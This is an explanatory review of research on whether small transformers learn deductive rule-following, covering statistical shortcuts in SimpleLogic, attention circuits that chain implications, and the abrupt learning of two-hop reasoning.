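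Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on both generators made up for what each lacked. They ran the third model on LP*, a slight variant of Label-Priority that tends to provide more alternative proofs. It scored 92.5% at depth 2 but only 55.2% at depth 6. They found no sign that adding more kinds of training puzzles would eventually produce a model that could reason.

Vompa and Tammet, who used the same generators for their own models, describe a difference that may explain the failure on LP*. In the rules that Label-Priority builds from level to level, a false conclusion has only false premises, so checking one premise of such a rule gives the same result as checking all of them. LP* mixes true premises into the rules for false conclusions but keeps at least one premise false. A model that had learned to check only one premise per rule could therefore do well on Label-Priority and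 badly on LP*. This is a conjecture. Neither paper tests for this habit, and the random rules added in step 3 would make it unreliable even on Label-Priority.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to *statistical features*, statistics of a puzzle that correlate strongly with its label. Their main example is the number of rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the query is provable in 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a model could get more than nine in ten 80-rule puzzles right by always answering "true".

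The correlation arises because logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of facts and rules still follows when more are added. The example puzzle from the background has the facts a and d and the rules a→b, b∧d→c, c→e and f→e, which entail e but not f. Adding the rule b→f makes f provable too. Extra rules can therefore change an answer from "false" to "true", but never the reverse.

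Shortcuts in language datasets often come from how people collected or labelled the examples, and better data collection can fix them. For instance, annotators may use the word "not" more often in sentences they intend as contradictions. The link between rules and provability doesn't depend on collection or labelling, so Zhang and colleagues expect it in every dataset unless someone deliberately designs the dataset to remove it. They found it in puzzles from both generators and in uniformly drawn puzzles.

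However, monotonicity compares a puzzle with an enlarged copy of itself, while a dataset contains different puzzles. The correlation is therefore only a tendency, and the choice of generator can change its strength or even reverse it. For example, adding a fact can also make more propositions provable but never fewer, so one would expect puzzles with more facts to have "true" answers more often. In Vompa and Tammet's versions of the datasets, the correlation between the number of facts and the label is positive for Rule-Priority (0.12) but negative for Label-Priority (−0.17). A model that had learned from Rule-Priority to expect "true" when there are many facts would be misled on Label-Priority.

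A less obvious feature is the *branching factor*, which is the average number of propositions per rule, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. For a puzzle with $F$ facts and $R$ rules,

$$\text{branching factor} = \frac{F + \sum_{\text{rules}} \text{length}}{F + R},$$

where the length of a rule includes its conclusion. The example puzzle has two facts, three rules of length 2 and one of length 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 9)/6, or about 1.8. Replacing a→b with a∧f→b raises it to 2. It also makes b unprovable, since f is unprovable, and c and e with it. Rules with more premises are harder to satisfy, so a high branching factor should make "true" less likely, and in Zhang and colleagues' Rule-Priority data it does. (In Vompa and Tammet's versions the correlation is slightly positive for both generators, so this feature is not stable either.)

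The number of rules and the branching factor together predict the label better than either does alone. Such combinations need not be statistics that a person would think of, so a complete list is impossible. A model could therefore reach high accuracy by combining many weak cues, each of which holds only for puzzles from one generator.

### Removing the rule count as a cue

A feature can predict the label without BERT using it. To test whether BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the Rule-Priority dataset in which half the queries are provable for each number of rules, so that the number gives no information about the answer.

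The simplest way to do this is to discard puzzles with the more common label until the two labels are equally frequent. But that would leave few large puzzles to train on. Only 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules would remain, compared with 6,822 of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules. To keep puzzles of every size as common as before, the researchers generated ten times as many puzzles, 5.6 million in all, and selected from those. This took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. They balanced the labels only up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the puzzles, because going up to 110 rules would have required over 100 times the original amount of data.

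They then trained another BERT on the balanced dataset. These are the results at depth 6, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on Rule-Priority | Tested on balanced Rule-Priority | Tested on Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

Accuracy on Label-Priority rises from 57.3% to 68.1%. The gain is smaller on shallower puzzles (for example, 6.3 points at depth 5 and 2.7 at depth 4), where there was less room to improve. The balanced model never saw a Label-Priority puzzle in training, so this is good evidence that the imbalance in the original data made transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues report that T5, a transformer with a different design, also failed on the other distributions and generalised better once they balanced the number of rules.

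At depth 6, however, the balanced model still scores 26 points lower on Label-Priority than on the kind of puzzle it was trained on. The number of rules probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because it correlates positively with the label in both generators. Vompa and Tammet measured correlations of 0.28 for Rule-Priority and 0.42 for Label-Priority in their versions. The relationship has a different shape in each, so relying on it can still mislead a model, but this alone seems unlikely to bring accuracy close to chance.

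### How much BERT relies on the count

The second piece of evidence is in the first row of the table, where the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data falls from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced set. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop, because the balanced puzzles are selected from the same generator's output.

But a balanced subset can be harder than the full dataset. Balancing mostly removes provable queries from puzzles with many rules and unprovable queries from puzzles with few. The remaining puzzles include a larger share of unusual cases, such as an unprovable query in a puzzle whose 80 rules prove nearly everything else. These cases may be difficult for any imperfect method.

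The second row of the table gives a rough measure of this. The model trained on balanced data had little reason to learn the rule count as a cue, yet it also does worse on the balanced set, falling from 97.0% to 94.4%. If those 2.6 points reflect the extra difficulty, subtracting them from the other model's 7.2-point drop leaves 4.6 points for reliance on the count. The same calculation leaves 2 of 4 points at depth 5, and about one point or less at depths 0 to 4.

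Even the 4.6 points may overstate the model's reliance on the number of rules. The model trained on ordinary data saw few puzzles with many rules and an unprovable query, the kind that balancing makes more common. Its errors on these puzzles could come from too little training on them or from a tendency to answer "true" when there are many rules, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. A more direct test would take a puzzle with an unprovable query, add rules that leave the query unprovable, and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer "true".

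These results also show that BERT uses much more than the rule count. In the balanced set, guessing from the count would be right half the time for puzzles with up to 80 rules, but the ordinary model still answers 88.3% of the depth-6 puzzles correctly. That accuracy could come from other statistical features, some genuine rule application, or both. Zhang and colleagues compared inputs and answers without probing or patching the network, so their experiments don't identify the computation behind it.

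### The cost of removing more features

If one feature costs ten times the data, several cost far more. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of the puzzles with certain feature values are provable, and that $p$ is above one half. A balanced selection can use all the unprovable ones and equally many provable ones, which is a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the total. To end up with as many puzzles as before, one has to generate

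$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. The closer $p$ is to 1, the more puzzles go to waste. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for one combination of values in the Rule-Priority data:

| Feature values | Provable queries | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

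These figures are minimums, because other combinations of values may be even more lopsided, and the dataset needs enough puzzles to cover the most lopsided one. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential and conclude that removing many features together is computationally infeasible.

Their calculation assumes that one removes a feature by generating random puzzles and discarding most of them. One can also edit a puzzle so that its answer changes while its statistics stay nearly the same, which yields a matched pair without searching for a rare random puzzle. Vompa and Tammet later used this method to weaken these correlations, though they did not eliminate every possible cue. The table therefore shows that discarding puzzles scales badly, but it doesn't rule out a practical dataset that could teach the rules.

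### What BERT did not learn, and what it could learn

The transfer results show that the trained models did not learn sound inference for all of SimpleLogic. A procedure that correctly applies rules for up to six steps gives the right answer whichever generator produced the puzzle, and none of the models came close to doing this. This conclusion holds regardless of how much the models relied on the number of rules.

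The models may still have done some inference. The Rule-Priority model scored at least 99.3% up to depth 2 on puzzles from both generators, and cues like the number of rules seem unlikely to transfer that well. It may have applied rules for a few steps and relied on statistical cues for deeper puzzles. Zhang and colleagues point out that its accuracy never quite reached 100%, even on shallow puzzles from the generator it was trained on, but a slightly unreliable version of forward chaining would also make occasional errors.

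The hand-built BERT shows that the architecture can perform sound inference, so any obstacle to learning it from examples must lie in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that statistical features always exist, that models trained on data tend to learn them, and that nobody can remove them all. A language model often should learn such features. For example, the word "happy" is evidence that a review is positive. But in deduction, only the facts and rules determine the answer, so any other cue will sometimes be wrong.

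These errors complicate the argument, because training penalises them. A model that answered "true" to every 80-rule puzzle would be wrong 7.3% of the time, and training would adjust its weights to reduce those errors. Sound inference would make no mistakes, so the training objective favours it whenever the cues give wrong answers. But errors become rarer as a model combines more cues, and at 95–99% accuracy few remain to move it from a good approximation to the correct procedure. How close training gets to that procedure may therefore depend on the choice of puzzles, the number of layers, and whether the model is trained on only a final label or a full proof. The experiments with BERT and T5 mainly varied the choice of puzzles.

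The 2022 version of the paper says that BERT "always fails to generalize" to other distributions, and treats this as an illustration of how difficult it is in general to learn to reason. The 2023 version concludes more cautiously that training on datasets "might not be sufficient" to teach a model behaviours such as reasoning and planning. The evidence supports the cautious wording better, because it comes from a few generators and from models trained only on "true" or "false" answers.

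## A two-layer model that writes out a chain of implications

The BERT models on SimpleLogic learned only from the labels "true" and "false", which a model could often predict from patterns in the puzzles without deriving anything. Such patterns help much less when a model has to write out the derivation. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a very small transformer to write out a chain of rules before giving its verdict. It learned the task almost perfectly, and they could trace how it found each letter.

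### The puzzles and the model

Each puzzle lists five single-premise rules over the letters A to T and asks whether a sixth rule follows from them. The main example, with ">" for the arrow, is:

- Rules: C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E
- Query: A>F

The query, A→F, is itself a rule. It follows from the five rules exactly when F follows from those rules plus the fact A, so the task is forward chaining from a single fact.

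The correct output for the example is A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F and then 1 for "yes". If the chain breaks, the model should write the steps up to the break, fill the remaining places with underscores and end with 0. If C>K replaces C>D, for example, it should write A>B, B>C, C>K, underscores for the last two steps, and then 0. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

To generate a puzzle whose answer is "no", Maltoni and Ferrara proceed as follows:

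1. Pick seven different letters at random and join the first six into a chain of five rules. The query asks whether the first letter implies the sixth.
2. Choose one rule at random and replace its premise or its conclusion with the seventh letter, which breaks the chain.
3. Shuffle the rules.

To make a "yes" puzzle, the rules are kept and the query is changed so that its last letter is the one where the chain from its first letter ends. The answer therefore depends on how the query fits the rules. No letter begins more than one rule, so the model never has to choose between two next steps.

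There are hundreds of billions of possible puzzles. The training set contains 3,072 of them, half with the answer "yes", and the test set contains another 1,024.

The model is based on NanoGPT, a small implementation of the GPT-2 design with causal attention. To make it easier to analyze, the researchers cut it from six layers to two and from eight heads per layer to one, and removed the feed-forward blocks. They also widened the residual stream from 64 entries to 128, because a single head needed more room. The resulting model has 144,384 parameters. In successful runs, it reaches about 100% accuracy on both the training and the test puzzles within a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data).

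### From A to F, one lookup at a time

The model writes one character at a time. Since the punctuation always comes in the same places, the model can place each ">" and comma using position alone. The table shows how it finds the other characters in the example.

| Written so far | Layer 1 copies to the last position | Layer 2 finds | Next character |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | A, from the query | – | A |
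| A> | A | the conclusion of A>B | B |
| A>B, | B | the premise of B>C | B |
| A>B,B> | B | the conclusion of B>C | C |
| … B>C, | C | the premise of C>D | C |
| … C> | C | the conclusion of C>D | D |
| … C>D, | D | the premise of D>E | D |
| … D> | D | the conclusion of D>E | E |
| … D>E, | E | the premise of E>F | E |
| … E> | E | the conclusion of E>F | F |
| … E>F- | F, from the query | F in the written chain | 1 |

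A start marker separates the puzzle from the output. Layer 1 copies A, the query's premise, to this marker, and the model writes A.

Next the model has to complete "A>", using the induction-head lookup from the background. Layer 1 has placed a record of A both at B in A>B and at the new ">", so layer 2 can match the two and copy B to the output. Here, though, a single head in layer 1 does both the two-place and the one-place copying, and the copying distance depends only on position. Averaging the attention weights over many puzzles confirmed this, because the copying links remained even though averaging removes any pattern tied to particular letters.

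After "A>B,", the model has to start the next rule, a step Maltoni and Ferrara call rule chaining. Layer 1 copies B to the comma's position. Layer 2 then finds B among the premises of the given rules, in B>C, and copies it to the output. B is also the conclusion of A>B, but a match there would not identify the next rule. The premises always occupy the same positions in the prompt, so the model can distinguish them from conclusions by position. When the researchers decoded the vectors at the premise positions after layer 1, the second-ranked token was a comma, so the query vector at the comma may match on both the letter and the comma.

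The model needs this search to detect a broken chain. If the chain has broken at C>K, no rule begins with K, and the model has to write an underscore instead of repeating K. When the chain continues, as it does with B, the model only has to repeat the letter already available at the comma. The worked example has no break, so it doesn't show how a failed search produces the underscore.

Rule chaining also deals with a weakness of induction heads, which complete a rule whether or not its premise holds. The model begins each new rule with the letter it has just derived, so the premise is always known to hold.

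The order of the rules in the prompt doesn't matter, even though attention is causal. The model makes every inference after the end of the prompt, where it can attend to all five rules.

To produce the verdict, layer 1 copies F, the query's conclusion, to the dash. Layer 2 then checks whether F is among the conclusions in the written chain. It reads the last conclusion from the final step and the other four from the commas, where layer 1 has already placed copies of B, C, D and E for rule chaining. The check has to cover all five places because the chain in a "yes" puzzle can have one to five steps.

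### Reading queries, keys and values

To see what the residual stream contains after layer 1, the researchers use the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the stream and shows which tokens score highest. The method works well here because the model has only two layers and uses the same token vectors for input and output. At the ">" after A, for example, the top token is A.

The logit lens does not work directly on a query, key or value vector, because the head has multiplied the residual vector by a matrix $W$, which changes its coordinates. With a single head, $W$ is a 128-by-128 matrix that can usually be inverted, but applying the exact inverse would not help because it would recover the whole residual vector, including everything the head barely uses.

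Maltoni and Ferrara therefore use a truncated pseudoinverse. They decompose the matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top ,$$

where the diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. These measure how strongly $W$ passes on each of 128 directions in the residual stream. They keep only the $k$ largest, enough to make up a chosen share of the sum of all singular values, and invert that part:

$$W_k^{+} = V_k \Sigma_k^{+} U_k^\top .$$

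Applying $W_k^{+}$ to a query vector maps it back into the residual stream, leaving out the directions that $W$ passes on weakly. The logit lens can then decode the result. When the model completes "A>", the query decodes to A, the matching key to A and the value to B.

The researchers choose the share to keep by hand. For queries and values, 75–85% works best, which leaves about 50 of the 128 dimensions. Keys require 95–99%, which leaves about 110 dimensions and so filters out very little. Reading A from a key is therefore only weak evidence that the key picks out A specifically.

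The method also examines the query and key matrices separately, although an attention score depends on how they combine. A direction that is strong in the queries has no effect if no key contains it. In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the combination in a three-layer model that follows two links of a chain and answers directly. They multiplied the matrices that store a token in an earlier layer by those that compare it in a later one, and the product was close to the identity matrix. This gives a high score whenever two positions hold the same token, whichever token it is, which helps explain why the model still solved over 82% of puzzles containing a token that had never appeared in training.

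### How strong the evidence is

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Maltoni and Ferrara report checks on 4,096 new puzzles. A rank of 1 means the expected token scored highest.

| Check | Rule completion | Rule chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the token copied by layer 1 | 1.072 | 1.011 |
| Layer 2 attention on the expected source | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Average rank of the expected token in the query | 1.006 | 1.000 |
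| Average rank of the expected token in the key | 1.040 | 1.015 |
| Average rank of the expected token in the value | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Layer 2 has one head and only the output layer comes after it, so its attention pattern is much less likely to have little effect on the answer than a pattern in a larger network. If 99.2% of the attention at ">" goes to B, layer 2 can add almost nothing except the value from B. The information already at that position is mainly about A, which is not enough by itself for the model to write B.

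All of this evidence comes from inspection, however, and the researchers call their own techniques passive. They did not patch any vectors to see whether the output changed. One such test would be to overwrite the record of A at the conclusion of A>B with a record of another letter. If the account is right, the model should then fail to find B. *Backward Chaining Circuits in a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Reasoning Task*, a related study of path-finding in trees, supports its circuit with both causal and correlational evidence.

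The account of the final verdict has the weakest support. The checks on 4,096 puzzles don't cover it, and F ranks only third among the tokens decoded at the dash. The researchers also had to lower their threshold for displaying attention links from 0.4 to 0.1 to show this stage. The links may be weak partly because the researchers averaged over "yes" puzzles with chains of different lengths, which spreads the attention over several positions.

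The course of training suggests that judging whether a chain answers the query is a separate skill from writing the chain. In one run, 20% of the outputs were fully correct at epoch 30, and the lookups worked well only for the first steps of a chain. By epoch 50, the model wrote every chain correctly, but its verdict was right only 54.7% of the time because the circuit that checks for F had not formed. The model reached full accuracy at around epoch 65.

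Only about 20% of the training runs converged within 250 epochs, compared with 80% for the full NanoGPT. The researchers consider this unimportant because they wanted to explain models that had learned the task, and the other converged models they examined worked in largely the same way. But the difference matters for understanding how readily training finds such a circuit. Two layers with one head each are enough to carry out the lookups, yet training found a solution much more often in the full model, which had parts it didn't strictly need.

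The test puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles, so these results don't show how the model handles distribution shift. They are still better evidence of rule-following than high accuracy on "true" or "false" labels, because a model cannot write whole chains correctly by guessing from general statistics of the puzzle. The mechanism depends on each step having only one possible next step. If a puzzle contained both A>B and A>G, the query vector at "A>" would match two keys, and the circuit described so far has no way to choose between them.

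### Training on yes-or-no answers alone

Models trained to output only 0 or 1 failed, even though they were much larger. The largest had six layers with eight heads each, feed-forward blocks and a residual stream of 128 entries, and was trained on 150,000 puzzles. It got nearly 100% of the training puzzles right but did little better than chance on new ones, so it had memorised the answers.

Six layers would have been enough to derive them. The first could combine the tokens of each rule, and the other five could do one lookup each.

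The model seems to have missed even some easy cases. If the breaks are spread evenly over the chain, about a tenth of the "no" puzzles have no rule that begins with the query's premise, and another tenth have no rule that ends with its conclusion. Every "yes" puzzle has both kinds of rule. Answering "no" only when one kind is missing would be about 60% accurate.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in general terms why such labels can teach so little. They ask how many input tokens a model must consider together to learn anything about the label beyond what token counts provide. In their main task, the links between $2n$ nodes form either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and the model must predict whether two given nodes are connected. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so a network that has learned to combine only a few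 links predicts no better than chance, and training has no partial success to build on. A GPT-2-style model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7. For a variant of the task, Abbe and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that training cannot efficiently do even slightly better than chance.

Random graphs were easier. A transformer reached over 80% accuracy on them, but further tests suggested it was guessing from how many links each node had.

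The implication puzzles partly resemble the ring task. A break usually leaves two pieces of chain, and the model must determine whether the query's conclusion ends the piece that starts with the query's premise. But some pieces are only one or two steps long, so partial progress should be possible. The argument from the ring task therefore only partly explains the failure. A network large enough to memorise 150,000 answers could also reduce its training error without learning any rules.

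Other models have learned to answer directly. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer model on final answers alone, but every puzzle took exactly two steps and the answer was one of many tokens, so a guess was unlikely to be right. Much deeper models have also learned to give yes-or-no answers to Horn-rule puzzles. The failure on implications in one training set-up therefore does not show that yes-or-no labels can never teach deduction.

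### Counting letters

Maltoni and Ferrara did get a small model to answer correctly without written steps when they used an earlier version of the puzzle generator. The model had two layers with two attention heads each, plus feed-forward blocks, and they trained it on 36,864 puzzles. They found no induction heads in it, and further tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters in the prompt.

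In this version, every "yes" puzzle had a complete five-step chain, and only the "no" puzzles contained an extra letter that broke it. For example, the rules C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E use six letters, A to F. Replacing C>D with C>K adds a seventh letter and makes the answer "no". The number of different letters therefore predicted the label perfectly, whereas the number of rules in SimpleLogic is an imperfect predictor. A model that counted letters made no errors, so training did not push it to use deduction instead.

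The later generator puts the seventh letter into "yes" puzzles too. Only "yes" puzzles with a full five-step chain still have six letters, so counting letters is no longer enough to solve most puzzles.

A model trained with written steps on the biased puzzles behaved much like the two-layer model described above. Counting letters can predict the final 0 or 1 but not which letter follows A, so the model has to look up the rules to write the chain correctly, even when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly.

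The researchers found another such bias in a task about binary trees, where the model decides whether a given leaf can be reached from the root. Without written steps, a six-layer model reached 80–90% accuracy. But in the original data, whenever a parent was off the main path, its child had a higher number. After the researchers removed this pattern, accuracy fell to 50–60%.

### What written steps change

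When the model writes out its steps, each pass through the two layers needs only one lookup. According to Wang and colleagues, a model that answers directly has to keep each intermediate result in a separate part of the residual stream. In the simplest scheme, each step also needs its own layer. A model that writes each result down gives it a new position, so it can reuse the same storage. Two layers are then enough for any number of steps in principle, although the model trained on implications has learned positions for only five. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) found a comparable mechanism, which they call "iteration heads", in other transformers trained with written steps.

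Even one layer can be enough if each rule is a single token, because the model doesn't first have to combine the tokens for A, > and B. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task where the model must find the end of a chain.

But the steps have to come in an order that makes each one easy. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer model to write the path from the root of a binary tree to a given leaf. A node can have two children, so choosing the first step may require working out the whole path in advance. The model reached only 54% accuracy after 50 epochs. When it wrote the same paths from leaf to root, where each node has just one parent, it reached 99.7% after two epochs. A six-layer model learned to write the paths from the root with 99.9% accuracy. Pengmei and Mavromatis (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*,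 likewise found that written steps sped up learning but did not overcome the difficulty of harder tasks, such as finding the elements that lists have in common.

Written steps also provide more feedback in training. A five-step chain gives the model the correct letter at ten places, while a yes-or-no label gives it a single bit. The experiments on implications change the feedback and the computation at the same time, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

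He and colleagues separated the effect of intermediate feedback from that of written steps on a different task, parity, where a model has to decide whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. They trained four-layer models to predict the running result at every position without writing out any steps. These models solved the task in 15 of 18 runs, whereas models trained only on the final answer did not learn it. For parity, then, intermediate feedback was enough without written steps. The same might hold for implications, but it could matter that parity has a natural result at each position in the input, while the shuffled rules of a puzzle don't come in the order of the proof.

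A model can also learn to write out steps without being shown examples of them. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which a model can write output of any length and is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training puzzles start near the end of the chain. Without these easy puzzles, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer.

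Easy examples can similarly help a model that answers directly. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that combines $k$ permutations given in the prompt with $k$ hidden ones that the model has to learn. A transformer whose depth grows with $\log k$ can represent the solution. But if all the training examples have the full length, a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of gradient descent needs data or computation exponential in $k$. If shorter examples are added, polynomial amounts are enough. A mixture of lengths is not always sufficient, however, since Maltoni and Ferrara's direct-answer models failed even though their "yes" puzzles range from one step to five.

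Some steps of a written answer can serve as easy training examples. When the six-layer model learned to write paths from root to leaf, it first became accurate on the last nodes of each path, which are closest to the leaf and need the least looking ahead. After one epoch it was much better at these than at the early nodes, and the gap narrowed with further training. It also solved short paths before long ones. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that written steps can act as a curriculum, even in a task where they don't reduce the first step to a single lookup.

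## A three-layer model that learns to ignore distracting chains

The models that Maltoni and Ferrara trained on yes-or-no labels did not learn to chain rules inside their layers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave a small transformer an easier task, with only two rules to chain and a letter as the answer. Early in training, the model guessed among the possible answers, but then it abruptly learned to chain the rules.

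### Two rules among distractors

A prompt might contain the rules A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F, followed by the letter A. The final A acts as a fact, and the model has to output the end of the chain that starts there, which is C. The rules D→E and E→F form a distracting chain, which doesn't affect the answer.

Each training prompt contains five chains, four of which are distractors. Each prompt assigns its symbols afresh from a vocabulary of 30, so the model cannot memorise which symbol follows which. Rules from different chains can alternate, but the first rule of a chain always comes before the second. The prompts leave out the arrows, so the model would receive the example as A B D E B C E F A.

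Without distractors, the task has a shortcut that always works. If the prompt contains only A→B and B→C, then C is the only letter that appears as a conclusion but never as a premise, so a model can find it without checking how the rules connect. If the prompt also contains D→E and E→F, then F fits the same description, and the shortcut works half the time. With five chains, it works 20% of the time.

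Some pretrained language models behave as if they rely on this shortcut. Guo and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on English versions of the puzzle. In one version, the prompt gives a species' genus and that genus's family, and the model must name the species' family. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in every subject area they plotted. With several distracting chains, the model gave the end of each distracting chain about as much probability as the correct answer.

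They then fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. Afterwards it gave the correct answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to choose between two. Guo and colleagues conclude that it had switched to the mechanism they found in their small model, but they examined only Llama2-7B's answers, so their results would also fit other ways of ignoring distractors.

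### Guessing between the ends

The small model has three layers with one attention head each. Skipping all its feed-forward blocks barely changed its accuracy at any stage of training, so the attention heads must perform the computation.

By about step 400 of training, the model distinguished the ends of chains from the other letters but gave all the ends roughly equal probability. Guo and colleagues describe how it did this. In layer 2, each conclusion attended equally to all the premises before it and stored a mixture of them. In layer 3, the final letter attended equally to all the conclusions. Each conclusion raised the score of its own letter and lowered the scores of the premises stored with it.

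An illustration in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* uses scores of 10 and −10. Applied to the example, they give:

| Conclusion attended to | B | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in A→B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E in D→E | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C in B→C | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F in E→F | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Average | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

B and E have lower averages because they also appear as premises. Softmax over these four averages gives C and F about 48% each. The calculation doesn't depend on the final letter, so the model would make the same guess if the prompt ended in D.

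The trained model's scores are less tidy. At step 400, the value vector of an end letter raised that letter's own score by 7.14 but lowered the scores of earlier linking letters, such as B, by only 1.55, so it probably takes several later conclusions to cancel a linking letter's score. The scores of linking letters later in the prompt barely changed (−0.02), which indicates that the model took the premises from the prompt and had not memorised symbols to avoid.

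### Following the chain

Around step 800, accuracy rose sharply, and it soon approached 100%. The attention patterns at step 10,000 show a different method. On the example it works like this:

1. In layer 1, each conclusion copies its own premise. The B in A→B now also carries A, and C carries B. In the distracting chain, E carries D and F carries E.
2. In layer 2, the final A searches for a conclusion that carries A. It finds the B in A→B and copies B.
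3. In layer 3, the final position uses this B to search for a conclusion that carries B. It finds C and copies it to the output.

The distracting chain has no effect because neither D nor E matches the final position's query. Adding more chains would not change this. The model does the same kind of lookup as the two-layer model that writes out implications, but it does the second lookup one layer higher instead of after writing a letter. Following $k$ rules this way takes $k+1$ layers.

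The model could also have joined the two rules first, still using three layers. In layer 2, C could find the B in A→B and copy the A stored there. The final A could then find C directly in layer 3. But joining pairs saves no layers when there are only two rules. The models that Sanford and colleagues trained seem to have learned to join pairs, but they had too few layers to do up to 16 lookups one by one, which may explain the difference.

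### Why the change is abrupt

To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the final mechanism to three numbers. The parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly the heads in layers 1, 2 and 3 favour the right position. The resulting attention weights are

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N),$$

where

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

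approximates softmax when one position has the score $u$ and $M$ others have a score of zero. A larger $w_3$ makes the correct answer more probable.

Each layer depends on the ones below. If layer 1 has not copied A to B, layer 2 has nothing to match, and layer 3 has nothing to search for. In the formula for $w_3$, the product $w_1 w_2$ multiplies $\gamma$. With training sequences of length $N = 23$ and all three parameters at zero, that product is 1/24 × 1/47, or less than 0.001, so changing $\gamma$ makes almost no difference at first. As $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow, $\gamma$ matters more, and a larger $\gamma$ makes further growth in $w_1$ and $w_2$ more useful. When Guo and colleagues trained this reduced model, its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly as all three parameters rose together.

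The full transformer's loss falls gradually during the first 400 steps, while it learns to guess. The reduced model cannot guess, and its loss shows no gradual fall. Guo and colleagues take this to confirm that guessing causes the slow early progress and chaining causes the jump. The simulation does show that chaining can produce a sudden jump by itself. It is weaker evidence about what happened inside the transformer, because the researchers built the reduced model around the mechanism they wanted to test. A more direct check would be to retrain the transformer with the attention links used for guessing blocked.

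The paper's descriptions of layer 1 also conflict. The main text describes it as copying premises during both stages, but the appendix describes it as attending equally to all earlier tokens at step 400. The guessing method works either way, since it doesn't use those copies. If the appendix is right, then at step 400, halfway to the jump, the model had not yet built even the first part of the chaining circuit.

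### Different circuits for the same task

Guo and colleagues report consistent results across training runs, but their model has only three heads, which leaves little room for variation. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies much deeper models on a similar "retrieval" problem with four chains of equal length, where the model has to follow the right chain from each of four starting symbols.

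Some language models can already do this. In Muşat's tests, they solved puzzles with up to five links almost perfectly, answering directly and without fine-tuning, even though each prompt interleaved several chains. So the guessing that Guo and colleagues saw in Llama2-7B is not a general limit of language models. Chaining seems to be harder when the model has to recall the facts from training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such questions correctly with two steps and 34% with three.

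Muşat trained three small models with 12 layers and one head per layer on chains of three links. All three learned the task, each using only four of its heads. The first of these heads always connected the two symbols of a rule, like layer 1 in Guo's model. The rest of the circuit differed greatly between models.

Three heads would have been enough. Suppose the rules are C→D, B→C and A→B, in that order, and the prompt ends in A:

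1. The first head copies each premise to its conclusion.
2. The second head does two lookups at once. The final A finds the B in A→B, while the C in B→C finds D in C→D and copies it.
3. The third head uses B at the final position to find the C in B→C, and collects D along with it.

Muşat notes that one of the models could similarly have used one fewer head by combining the work of layers 7 and 11. With 12 layers available, a redundant head does little harm, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

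The evidence for these circuits is stronger than for Guo's model, because Muşat intervened on the attention patterns. He replaced the patterns of the apparently idle heads with uninformative ones and forced each useful head to attend only to the positions his account predicted. Each symbol was a random vector with entries of variance 1, so a model that always output zeros would have a mean squared error of about 1. The trained models had errors below 0.01 before these changes and below 0.05 after them. Disabling any single useful link then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89.

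The first useful head was an exception, as disabling it left the error between 0.05 and 0.1. The later heads normally use its copies to determine where to attend, but Muşat had already fixed their attention in this test, so the result does not show that the head is unimportant.

Models can also learn the one-step-per-layer method in some training runs but not others. In the experiments described in *training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, models trained on answers alone learned it inconsistently, but those that learned it kept it when later trained to predict the whole sequence.

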